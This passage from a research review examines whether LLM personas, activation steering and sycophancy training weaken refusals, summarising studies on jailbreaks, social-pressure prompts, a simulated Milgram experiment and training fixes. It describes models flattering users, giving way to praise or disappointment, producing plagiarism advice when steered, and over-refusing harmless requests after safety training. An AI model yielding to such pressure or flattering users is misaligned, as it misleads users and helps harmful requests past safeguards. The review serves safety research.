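Nova's five-point rise with the agreeable persona comes from a single answer. The extraverted persona led to only three more accepted claims than the agreeable one, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that enthusiasm does more damage than agreeableness. The extraverted persona's rise over no persona could also easily be chance (p = 0.17).

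Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the individual comparisons are weak, and rely instead on all five Big Five personas having raised Nova's rate. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but all of them use the same result for Nova without a persona. If that result was low by chance, all five personas would look worse than they are. If all six conditions were equally sycophantic and there were no ties, the one without a persona would have the lowest measured rate one time in six, or about 17% of the time.

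Claude's results vary much less, but three errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 38%, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect on Claude either.

The sceptic persona gave the most promising result. Its prompt instructed the model to question assumptions, look for weaknesses and value correctness above politeness, and Nova accepted one false claim instead of six. The reported p-value of 0.046 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction. A two-sided test gives about 0.09. All 20 claims were false, so a persona that contradicted everything would have scored perfectly. A better test would include true claims, since Pulipaka and colleagues are right that rejecting good evidence is also a failure.

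Zhang and colleagues suggest putting sceptical instructions underneath a friendlier persona. A customer service bot could then be cheerful while still checking what customers tell it. The researchers have not tested this combination, and the two sets of instructions might interfere with each other.

They also propose treating a model as safe to customize if its most and least sycophantic personas differ by less than 10 points, or two answers out of 20. This rule penalizes a model for improving, since 25 of the 45 points between Nova's extremes come from the sceptic persona making it less sycophantic. The experiment didn't include harmful requests, so a model could pass and still be easy to talk into giving dangerous help.

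### Harmful output and low agreeableness

When researchers measure harm instead of agreement, disagreeable personas usually do worse. In *Bullying the Machine* (Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli, 2025), one model spent five rounds putting mostly hostile pressure on another to make it produce harmful content. The target's persona had one Big Five trait strengthened or weakened. Weakening agreeableness or conscientiousness generally raised the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, and strengthening either trait lowered it. Strengthening extraversion raised the share. The pattern was similar in all four models tested.

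The effect of agreeableness was less consistent in a larger test with 520 harmful requests. When the attacker simply repeated the request, weakening agreeableness raised the share of unsafe conversations from 2.1% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 42.3% to 59.0% in Mistral 7B, but lowered it from 49.0% to 4.2% in Gemma 3. The test did not include personas with strengthened agreeableness.

Some of the responses counted as harmful may also have been merely rude. Xu and colleagues used a classifier that flags 14 kinds of unsafe language, including hate speech, and their disagreeable persona was cold, quarrelsome and sometimes rude. The persona could have triggered the classifier by insulting the attacker without giving any dangerous help. The share of unsafe conversations also rose with every round, which could be because each round gave the model another chance to fail.

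Personas with similar agreeableness scores can have different effects on safety. On a personality questionnaire, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.7 for agreeableness without a persona, 47.7 with the extraverted persona and 49.0 with the agreeable persona. Yet the extraverted persona made conversations less safe, while the agreeable one made them safer.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a model's willingness to give way is separate from its moral judgement. The researchers prompted five models to show high, neutral or low levels of each Big Five trait. In one test, they asked factual questions, rejected the model's answers and recorded how often it changed them. In another, they asked for moral judgements about everyday situations.

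| Measure and persona | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer: no persona | 9.5% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 62.5% | 40.5% |
| Changed answer: high agreeableness | 16.0% | 91.5% | 92.8% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Changed answer: neutral | 1.2% | 73.5% | 37.6% | 31.6% | 26.1% |
| Changed answer: low agreeableness | 1.6% | 58.1% | 6.4% | 23.9% | 13.2% |
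| Correct moral judgements: no persona | 71.4% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 71.5% |
| Correct moral judgements: high agreeableness | 72.4% | 59.6% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| Correct moral judgements: neutral | 64.7% | 60.7% | 70.4% | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| Correct moral judgements: low agreeableness | 41.3% | 43.0% | 38.4% | 44.7% | 39.5% |

The disagreeable persona made all five models more likely to stand by their answers and much worse at moral judgement. Each moral question had two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The models scored below that with the disagreeable persona, which suggests that they often identified the right answer and gave the other one to stay in character.

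The prompts largely explain this. They described the agreeable persona as "extremely moral, extremely honest, extremely kind" and the disagreeable one as immoral, dishonest and unkind. Telling a model that it is immoral is a fairly direct instruction to fail a test of morality. The word "honest" also makes the agreeable persona a poor test of sycophancy, because an honest character has a reason to keep a correct answer.

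Prompting for high agreeableness clearly made only two of the five models change their answers more often, and it made Llama 4 Maverick change them less often. The neutral prompt, which told the model to be neither agreeable nor disagreeable, made all five models change their answers less often and raised their accuracy on TruthfulQA by 3.0 to 9.2 points, with at most a moderate loss on the moral questions. Prompting can therefore make a model less yielding without making it much less moral. The benefit may not come from agreeableness itself, though, because neutral prompts for conscientiousness and extraversion also made every model change its answers less often.

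Low conscientiousness had the largest effect on GPT-4.1. When the prompt told it to be careless, lazy and irresponsible, it changed its answer 98.8% of the time, compared with 9.5% without a persona. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell from 84.6% to 67.8%. A character who cares little about being right has no reason to defend an answer, even if the character is unfriendly.

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model refuses a harmful request, although Fitz and colleagues describe them as safety benchmarks. One tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, but a model can answer many questions about pathogens correctly and still refuse to help anyone misuse them.

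### Rudeness, flattery and jailbreaks

Models given agreeable personas also write less offensive text. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked three models to finish sentences whose openings tend to lead to abusive language. An automated tool rated how toxic each completion was, and the table shows the average on a scale from 0 to 100.

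| Persona | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 21.2 | 26.1 |
| High agreeableness | 6.4 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Low agreeableness | 33.0 | 31.8 | 36.7 |

Low agreeableness also made the models rely more on social stereotypes when a question gave too little information to answer. High agreeableness reduced this reliance in two models and made almost no difference in Llama.

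These improvements are real but of limited use for predicting whether a model will comply with harmful requests. A polite email tricking a pensioner out of their savings would get a low toxicity score, so an agreeable persona might look very safe on this test while helping with fraud.

The experiment also separates agreeableness from flattery. Wang and colleagues used HEXACO, which treats sincerity and modesty as part of a separate trait called honesty-humility. In the sentence-completion test, personas low in this trait produced less toxic text than models without a persona, partly by praising people excessively. When one opening invited an insult for anyone who criticizes the speaker, the insincere persona called the critic a genius, while the agreeable one welcomed the criticism as a chance to learn. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the flattery occurred, but if it comes mainly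 from insincerity, asking a model to be agreeable may not be what makes it flatter people.

An older study by a different group suggests the opposite about jailbreaks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test that many psychologists distrust. The test's closest match to agreeableness is its "feeling" type, which gives weight to personal values and other people's emotions. Models that leaned towards feeling, extraversion and intuition were easier to jailbreak.

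The "feeling" models also did better on a test of toxic language. These findings are compatible if a considerate model avoids offensive wording but is more easily persuaded to help. The evidence is dated because the models with different personalities were versions of Llama 2 7B and Baichuan 7B. Another team had also created the personalities by fine-tuning, which may have weakened some models' refusals more than others for reasons unrelated to personality, as it did in the warmth experiments.

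Extraversion has been linked to worse results more consistently than agreeableness. It raised the rate of unsafe conversations in Xu and colleagues' experiment and lowered TruthfulQA accuracy in all five of Fitz and colleagues' models, by 3.1 to 9.4 points. It was also associated with easier jailbreaks in the 2024 work and with the most errors from Nova Lite, although the Nova Lite result is very uncertain. Descriptions of extraverts often include boldness, enthusiasm and a preference for action, any of which could make a model answer before considering whether it should. Developers may have as much reason to test for this in a lively assistant as in a kind one.

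### Obedience in a simulated Milgram experiment

In 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment on obedience. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The teachers did not know that the shocks were fake. At 315 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Many teachers carried on when the experimenter told them to.

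The experiment separates two parts of agreeableness that most tests combine. A teacher who wants to cooperate with the experimenter should continue, while one who sympathizes with the learner should stop. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a 2015 version by Bègue and colleagues, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, as did more conscientious people. A plausible reason for the first result is that agreeable people dislike open confrontation, and stopping requires confronting the experimenter.

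Zakazov and colleagues tested whether models given an agreeable persona behave like agreeable people. They turned Milgram's obedience experiment into a story about "The Teacher" and listed the character's personality traits in the introduction. At each stage, the story gave the voltage and the learner's answer, and the model wrote what the teacher did next. A model then judged whether the teacher had stopped or hesitated. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter in the story insisted. The run ended when the teacher stopped, kept resisting after repeated demands or reached the maximum voltage.

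They ran the story 50 times for each persona. A higher number in the table means that the teacher obeyed for longer.

| Average stage at which the run ended | No persona | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

In the models, the most agreeable teachers withdrew earlier, the opposite of the pattern in people. In GPT-4o, all of them stopped before the learner began pounding on the wall. They often expressed concern for the learner and apologized for the shocks. GPT-4o's agreeable teachers also resisted more often, about 1.1 times per stage compared with 0.5 without a persona. The least agreeable teachers rarely withdrew. Conscientiousness made no significant difference to when the teachers stopped, although in people it went with stronger shocks.

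The result for GPT-4o held when the story's introduction was changed, with an average stopping point of 35.3 for the least agreeable teachers and 7.1 for the most agreeable. The other two models were less predictable. The stopping points of their most agreeable teachers had a standard deviation of about 13 stages, so some must have continued well past the average.

A second experiment suggests that the agreeable persona was not more inclined to resist in every situation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Models with more agreeable personas tended to accept unfair offers more often, as agreeable people do. The agreeable persona accepted a loss of its own but objected to hurting someone else. This is reassuring for requests with an obvious victim, but less so when the harm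 falls on the user or on someone the user never mentions.

The Milgram story still differs from a conversation with an assistant because the model describes what a character would do instead of responding to a request for help. A model could write about a teacher who walks out and then comply with its user's next harmful request. Zakazov and colleagues also excluded several models that could not follow the format, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which repeatedly responded that it could not pretend. The results therefore come only from models that followed the format and played the role.

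### Whether models read "agreeable" as "good"

Zakazov and colleagues think that agreeableness worked as a rough measure of how good or evil the teacher was. This fits most of the other results. If a model takes "agreeable" to mean "good", an agreeable persona should avoid abuse, judge moral questions well and refuse to hurt the learner, while a disagreeable one should act like a villain, much as the role-playing models trained on Gaston and Freddy Krueger did.

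The wording of the prompts makes this reading almost unavoidable. Fitz and colleagues used the words "moral" and "immoral" in theirs, and Xu and colleagues described the agreeable persona as unselfish and kind to almost everyone. The explanation is probably right for these experiments, but it may reflect the researchers' adjectives more than how models understand the trait. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues gave Claude and Nova Lite emphasizes cooperation and harmony and does not mention morality. This prompt would be the most useful one to test on harmful requests, but they used it only with false claims and ordinary tasks.

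Another reason low agreeableness has the more dramatic effects is that chat models are already agreeable. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4.1 scored 4.13 for agreeableness without any persona. The agreeable prompt raised this only to 4.92, but the disagreeable prompt lowered it to 1.00. Llama 3 70B also started above 4. These experiments therefore mostly show what happens when a model stops being agreeable. Developers who worry about excessive warmth need to know what happens in the narrow range above the default, where Fitz and colleagues found small and inconsistent changes.

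A better experiment would vary kindness and compliance separately. It could give a model four personas and ask each to help a user read their partner's private messages. Two personas would be kind, one that finds it hard to say no and one that is comfortable with conflict. The other two would be indifferent to other people, one obliging and one stubborn. If kindness protects against harmful requests, both kind personas should refuse more often than the indifferent ones. If a dislike of conflict is the danger, the kind persona that finds it hard to say no should help more often than the kind persona that is comfortable with conflict.

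### From prompts to training

Prompting a model to adopt a personality can produce different results from training it to have one, so a safe result from a prompt is not good evidence that the training would be safe. A persona prompt leaves the model's refusal training in place, whereas fine-tuning can undo some of it, even when the examples are harmless. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a warm system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect on errors than warmth training did. Some personas that look safe when prompted also become unsafe when researchers steer the model's internal states towards them.

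Training can also change how a model responds to a prompt. Zakazov and colleagues compared the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o and found that the later one reacted much more strongly to the instruction to be agreeable. The same persona prompt that passed a safety test in May might have produced quite different behavior in August.

Prompt experiments are most directly useful for products whose personality comes only from a system prompt. Even for these products, the results depend on the developer's wording. "Be kind and honest" and "be supportive and never argue" would both produce a bot most people would call agreeable, but only the second tells it to give in to the user.

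## Experiments that alter sycophancy or personality inside the model and test refusal

Results depend less on a prompt's wording when researchers change a model's internal states. If sycophancy causes harmful compliance, reducing it inside a model should make the model refuse more harmful requests. In the most direct of these experiments, there was little sign of this with plain requests, but the effect was much larger when the user added social pressure.

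### How researchers change a trait inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has an internal state for every word or part of a word, which in the smallest model in the first experiment below is a list of 2,048 numbers. Activation steering adds another fixed list to the state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original state, v is a direction associated with some trait, and α sets how hard to push. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The prompt stays the same, and so do the model's weights, which are the values it learned in training.

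Researchers usually find v the way Cheung and Yang found their warmth direction, by subtracting the average state for one set of texts from the average for another. For sycophancy, one pair of texts might be two replies to a user who plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, one encouraging the plan and the other pointing out the risk. Averaging over hundreds of pairs on different subjects cancels out details like the restaurant and leaves the difference between encouraging and questioning. It also leaves anything else that consistently separates the two sets, such as length or enthusiasm.

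A sparse autoencoder can give a narrower direction. This second network breaks each state down into a few active "features" from a dictionary of tens of thousands, and researchers can add or subtract a single feature. With either method, a large enough change in any direction may disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random directions.

### Less sycophancy, but few extra refusals

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) studied Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each model wrote a sycophantic answer and an independent answer to 1,400 requests of seven kinds, including bad plans, false premises and one-sided accounts of a quarrel. The researchers chose the feature that differed most between the two sets of answers and used it to steer the models. In the smallest model, adding the feature turned 87.7% of independent answers sycophantic, and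 subtracting it turned 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent.

Steering works only while it is applied, and Wang and colleagues wanted a lasting change. They trained the models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers. In some runs, they added the sycophancy feature throughout training and removed it afterwards, to reduce how much sycophancy the models learned. The added feature already makes the models' answers more sycophantic, so training needs to change the weights less to match the sycophantic examples.

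A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let a be the model's own contribution along the sycophancy direction, a₀ its value before training, a† the value that the examples call for, and β the amount that the researchers add. Training then settles on the a that minimizes

J(a) = (w/2)(a + β − a†)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²,

where w is the importance of fitting the examples and ρ is the model's resistance to change. Compared with training without the addition, the best value of a shifts by −wβ/(w + ρ). A positive β therefore leaves the model less sycophantic once the researchers remove the feature, and a negative β leaves it more so. The experiments bore this out at modest strengths. Stronger additions sometimes damaged the models' answers.

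In the largest model, ordinary training on the sycophantic answers produced sycophancy on 345 of 400 test prompts. With the feature added during training, the number fell to 131, a drop of 53.5 percentage points. The model's refusals of plain harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296, an increase of 1.7 percentage points.

The smaller models showed no benefit at the settings chosen for this test. In the 2-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and the refusal rate fell by 7.1 points. In the 9-billion model, sycophancy fell greatly and refusals fell slightly. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the feature during training, all three models became more sycophantic, but their refusal rates stayed close to those after ordinary training.

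Switching from adding the sycophancy feature to subtracting it changed the sycophancy rate by an average of 36.8 points in the smallest model, 6.5 in the middle one and 41.0 in the largest. None of the nine random features changed it by more than 15.0 points, so the sycophancy feature had a fairly specific effect on sycophancy. But some random features raised the refusal rate at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so there is no good reason to credit the largest model's small increase in refusals to lower sycophancy.

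The design should have made a link between sycophancy and refusal easier to find, because harmful requests were part of both the method and the test. They were one of the seven kinds of prompt that Wang and colleagues used to identify the feature, with giving help as the sycophantic answer, and they made up 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test. Even with this overlap, a large change in sycophancy had no consistent effect on plain refusals. The experiment is narrower than its title suggests, because it limits sycophancy that the researchers were training into the model. A finished chat model made less sycophantic than usual might respond differently.

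### Refusals when the user adds pressure

Wang and colleagues then sent the same 296 requests with a short addition that combined a request for a direct answer with praise for the model, an appeal to trust, a claim that the user depended on the model, or disappointment in other assistants. The table shows the refusal rates.

| Model | Training | Plain request | With social pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
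| Qwen3.5 2B | None | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| | Sycophantic answers | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| | Sycophantic answers, feature added | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | None | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| | Sycophantic answers | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| | Sycophantic answers, feature added | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | None | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| | Sycophantic answers | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| | Sycophantic answers, feature added | 85.8% | 90.5% |

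Before training on sycophantic answers, all three models refused more often under pressure than without it, possibly because a plea not to refuse signals that there is something to refuse. After the training, pressure lowered the refusal rates of the two larger models by 12.8 and 16.2 percentage points.

The same training also lowered the two larger models' scores on plain requests by 8.8 and 8.4 points, so some of the damage was general. But their scores fell by 25.3 and 27.7 points under pressure, so roughly 17 and 19 points of the loss appeared only when the user pressured them. Of the experiments so far, this one gives the best evidence that learning to please people makes a model easier to persuade. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison model trained on the independent answers. Half of the training data came from Alpaca, which Qi and colleagues found can weaken refusals by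 itself, though it is not obvious why general damage would be so much larger on requests with pressure.

Adding the feature during training prevented much of the loss. The largest model kept 78 (95%) of the 82 refusals it would otherwise have lost under pressure, and the 9-billion-parameter model kept 43 of 75. Both trained versions of the largest model refused the same 235 plain requests. Under pressure, the ordinary version gave harmful help with 54 of these when the version trained with the feature did not, and the reverse never happened.

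The evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the loss. Wang and colleagues call the revised settings that produced the recovery exploratory, and in the largest model they added the feature six times as strongly as in the run that reduced sycophancy by 62%. They report no comparison with random features for the pressure test. At high strengths, random features could reduce sycophancy in the largest model as much as the chosen one did, so the recovery may come from interfering with the training in general.

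The smallest model's plain refusals fell by 7.1 points at one strength setting and rose by 33.8 points at double that setting. This increase is a clear exception to the finding that plain refusals hardly improve, and the simplified mathematics does not explain it.

### A kind and careful persona that became unsafe

Steering a model towards an agreeable personality can have very different results from prompting it to adopt one. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for 24 Big Five personas, using about 380 harmful requests and a classifier that flags unsafe replies. One persona combined high conscientiousness with high agreeableness, and its prompt described someone organized, thorough, sympathetic, kind and warm. With that prompt, 3.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were unsafe, close to the 3.3% with a neutral prompt. With steering towards the same two traits,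 81.8% were unsafe. Asked how to plagiarize without getting caught, the prompted model refused, while the steered model called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and offered strategies.

To check whether the steering was too strong, Li and colleagues had another model rate how clearly each version expressed its personality in answers to 50 everyday questions. Of the five strengths they tried, the one in the main experiment matched the prompts most closely on average, although the match was rougher for this persona. They also tested five personas at a quarter of that strength. Fewer replies were unsafe, but the personas that were safest when prompted still tended to be the most dangerous when steered.

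Li and colleagues base their explanation on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal states, so moving the state along it makes a refusal more or less likely. Li and colleagues measured the angle between this direction and each personality direction in Llama. The average cosine was −0.164 for conscientiousness, −0.105 for agreeableness and +0.079 for neuroticism, where −1 would mean pointing directly away from refusal. Steering towards conscientiousness or agreeableness should therefore make the model slightly less likely to refuse. The effect should be small because even a cosine of −0.164 is an angle of about 99 degrees, barely past perpendicular.

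The single-trait results help to show whether agreeableness or conscientiousness was responsible. The table gives the share of Llama's replies that were unsafe.

| Trait | High, prompted | Low, prompted | High, steered | Low, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% |
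| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% |

Either trait alone made most replies unsafe, and combining them added little. But high openness had at least as large an effect as either, and a persona low in openness, extraversion and neuroticism reached 78.5% without any steering towards kindness or diligence. So the result is poor evidence that cooperativeness in particular weakens refusals.

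Steering Llama away from agreeableness also raised the share of unsafe replies, from about 4% without steering to 45.3%. This is hard to explain with the refusal direction, because if agreeableness points away from refusal, steering the opposite way should make the model safer. Much of the increase may come from pushing Llama away from its normal states in any direction. Li and colleagues did not include random directions among their controls, so they cannot say how much.

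Comparing the high and low ends of a trait partly controls for this general damage. High agreeableness produced 27.0 points more unsafe replies than low agreeableness, and the gap for conscientiousness was larger, at 47.7 points. The evidence from the refusal direction is less clear. Li and colleagues single out conscientiousness because it points furthest from refusal on average across layers 8 to 24. But they steered only layers 8 to 15, where the average cosines were almost equal, at −0.17 for conscientiousness and −0.16 for agreeableness.

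The reversal did not appear in every model. The next table compares the unsafe replies from the conscientious and agreeable persona with the average for all steered personas.

| Model | Prompted | Steered | Average, all steered personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 81.8% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 6.3% | 60.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7.5% | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.3% | 11.5% | 10.8% |
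| Qwen3.5 27B | 6.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

The reversal clearly recurred in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues steered that model at four times the normal strength, but the figure was still 51.2% in a smaller test at normal strength. QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, showed no clear reversal. Qwen3.5 9B showed a weaker reversal with a different pattern, in which the combined persona was much less safe than high conscientiousness alone (3.5%) or high agreeableness alone (8.0%). In Gemma and the larger Qwen, steering towards the persona was no more dangerous than prompting for it.

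The prompted results are more relevant to ordinary chatbots because they show what happens when a model becomes more agreeable than it is by default. A prompt for high agreeableness lowered Gemma's rate of unsafe replies from 10.7% with the neutral prompt to 7.0%, and made little difference in Llama. In the two Qwen models, it raised the rate from 2.8% to 10.2% and from 4.3% to 10.3%. This increase may not be due to agreeableness, since every persona prompt made the Qwen models less safe than the neutral prompt did. The persona prompts told the model that it was a person, while the neutral prompt told it that it was a helpful AI assistant. The prompt for low agreeableness raised the Qwen models' rates much further, to 40.5% and 47.8%.

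### What a correlation in Gemini's replies can show

Another approach is to check, without altering the model, whether its sycophantic replies are also the ones that fail to refuse. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, collected 8,830 replies from eight versions of Gemini to 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. A Gemini model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and, separately, for failure to refuse. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both scores put the replies in the same order. A reply's rank on one score therefore accounts for about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in its rank on the other.

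A correlation of this size means that the two problems occur together more often than chance would predict, but one can still often occur without the other. In 18.8% of the replies, the model scored at least 3 for sycophancy, but the judge counted the reply as a refusal. In one of these, a user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and wanted to hear that it was a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary and received the highest sycophancy score, but the user had not asked for anything harmful.

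That example points to a problem with the measure. According to the judges' written reasons, only two of the seven prompt types consistently asked for something harmful. For the other five, "failure to refuse" often meant giving praise or reassurance, which is very different from helping with a crime.

The correlation also depends on who does the scoring. The Gemini judge gave both scores in a single response, so one score may have influenced the other. Three other model judges' scores gave correlations between 0.23 and 0.41 on a sample of the replies. Five human raters' scores gave a correlation of 0.71 on 73 replies, while the Gemini judge's scores for the same replies gave 0.07. The human raters included Keough and three members of Keough's family, so their result deserves little weight.

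Even a reliable correlation could not show that sycophancy causes compliance. Keough pooled replies written under three system prompts, two of which reduced sycophancy and increased refusals. Changing the prompt would therefore produce some correlation even if sycophancy and compliance did not affect each other.

The more informative comparison is between system prompts, one of which told Gemini to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises, without mentioning harmful requests. With that prompt, Gemini refused or redirected the user in 100% of its replies to unethical proposals, up from 84.9%. This suggests that telling a model to put truth above agreement can also make it resist harmful requests. Nobody had tested this with the similar sceptic persona. But Keough used only prompts that a model should resist in some way, so the instruction may have made Gemini more contrary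 in general.

### Training against both problems

Two training methods reduce harmful output without teaching the model a list of harmful topics. The experiments were not designed to test whether sycophancy and harmful compliance have a common cause, so the methods' success does not show that they do.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, treats both problems as failures to ignore irrelevant text. A model that can solve a sum should give the same answer even if the user prefers a different one, and a model that refuses a harmful request should still refuse when a jailbreak is added. Irpan and colleagues record the model's own reply to the plain version of a prompt, then train it to give that reply when the extra text is present. They use only harmful requests that the model already refused in their plain version,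 because the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

They also tried training the internal states instead of the replies. This second method minimizes the average of

‖h(prompt with extra text) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the state during training and h₀ is the state of the original model. The average covers every layer and the words that the two prompts share at the end. The table compares both methods.

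| Model | Resisted user's wrong answer: before | Trained on replies | Trained on states | Jailbreak success: before | Trained on replies | Trained on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
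| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

The jailbreak results come from ClearHarm, one of two test sets. On the other, training on replies produced smaller but still large reductions. Both kinds of training also made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer fewer harmless requests that look suspicious. In one test of such requests, it originally answered 98.1%, compared with 73.1% after training on replies and 95.2% after training on states. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would reduce this problem, but they did not test this.

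Irpan and colleagues trained against sycophancy and jailbreaks in separate runs and did not check whether fixing one reduced the other. Their method worked on both problems, but this does not show that the problems share a cause. The two versions of the method did about equally well on sycophancy, but the version that trains on the model's internal states was much weaker against jailbreaks. This could mean that the two problems involve different processes inside the model. It could also be because this version trains only on the words that the prompts share at the end, and there are fewer of these when a jailbreak adds text there.

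Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, came closer to testing whether better character carries over to refusals, because their training contains no harmful requests at all. It uses 66 short statements about personality. The model learns to agree with 45 that express conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability, and to disagree with 21 that express sycophancy, malice or a tendency to make things up. During training, an automatic search looks for the small change δ to the model's internal state that would do most to produce the wrong answer, and the model learns to answer correctly anyway. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that achieve

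min over θ of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, h + δ)],

where ε limits the size of the change. The search is in effect steering the model towards bad character, and the training teaches it to resist.

In Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful output in response to plain requests fell from 17% to 5%, and success rates for five kinds of automated jailbreak fell from 12–27% to 0–6%. Llama 2 7B improved much less. Its rate for plain requests stayed at 3%, and its jailbreak rates fell only from 7–40% to 6–34%.

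To check whether the content of the statements mattered, Le and colleagues reversed the correct answers, so that the model learned to endorse sycophancy and malice. One jailbreak then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model and 6% after the normal training. This also helps rule out the possibility that the normal training works only by teaching the model to say "I do not agree", because the reversed model had to disagree with more statements (45 instead of 21) and still became easier to jailbreak in that test.

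The improvement probably comes partly from greater caution, since the trained Llama 3 refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, achieved a better balance with Qwen3 8B, cutting jailbreak success to nearly zero while refusals of the same kind of harmless request rose from 53% to 66%. By default, this version trains the model only to reject undesirable statements, so the model apparently doesn't need to learn to endorse agreeable ones to get the benefit.

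The method shows that training on character can change how a model handles harmful requests. But Le and colleagues trained on sycophancy together with malice and several other traits, and they tested responses to harmful requests and general ability, but not sycophancy. Training a model to reject malice gives it a much more direct reason to refuse harmful requests than training it not to flatter.

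### Whether agreement and harmful compliance have a common cause

The evidence fits a partial overlap better than a single cause. A model might help with a harmful request because it sees nothing wrong with it, or because it recognizes the harm and gives way to the user. If m is the chance of the first and g is the chance of giving way when the model does recognize the harm, then

P(compliance) = m + (1 − m) × g.

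Reducing sycophancy should lower g but not m. A plain request puts little pressure on the model, so g is already small and reducing sycophancy barely changes how often the model refuses. Praise or disappointment makes a sycophantic model more likely to give way, which raises g. If m is 20%, for example, raising g from zero to 20% raises compliance from 20% to 36%. After sycophantic training, the largest model of Wang and colleagues showed a similar pattern, failing to refuse 19.6% of plain requests and 35.8% of those with pressure.

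This account is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether their models recognized a request as harmful, and they say that such a measure would be needed to claim that a model knowingly gave way. Pressure can also make harm easier to spot, which may be why the untrained models refused more often when the user pleaded with them. The account also does not cover Llama's failures under steering, which probably involve damage to the refusals themselves.

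A better test would reduce sycophancy in a finished chat model and use random directions as a control throughout. Researchers would ask the model separately whether each request is harmful, then send the request with and without social pressure. They would also add the same pressure to harmless requests, to check whether the model had merely become unhelpful. If the account is right, reducing sycophancy should mainly stop the model from helping with requests it has called harmful, and have little effect on its responses to harmful requests it fails to recognize.

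## Studies of how models change over long conversations

The comparison with improvisation predicts that each concession makes the next one more likely. A model that has accepted a user's unsupported story about a thieving brother should then be easier to persuade to help open the brother's email. Models do tend to fail more often in longer conversations, but there are at least four other possible reasons:

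- **More attempts.** Every message gives the model another chance to fail, even if nothing earlier in the conversation matters.
- **Thinly spread intent.** A harmful aim may be hard to detect when no single message contains much of it.
- **Fading instructions.** As the text grows, the model may give less weight to the system prompt at the top.
- **Persona drift.** The conversation may pull the model away from the assistant character that developers trained it to play.

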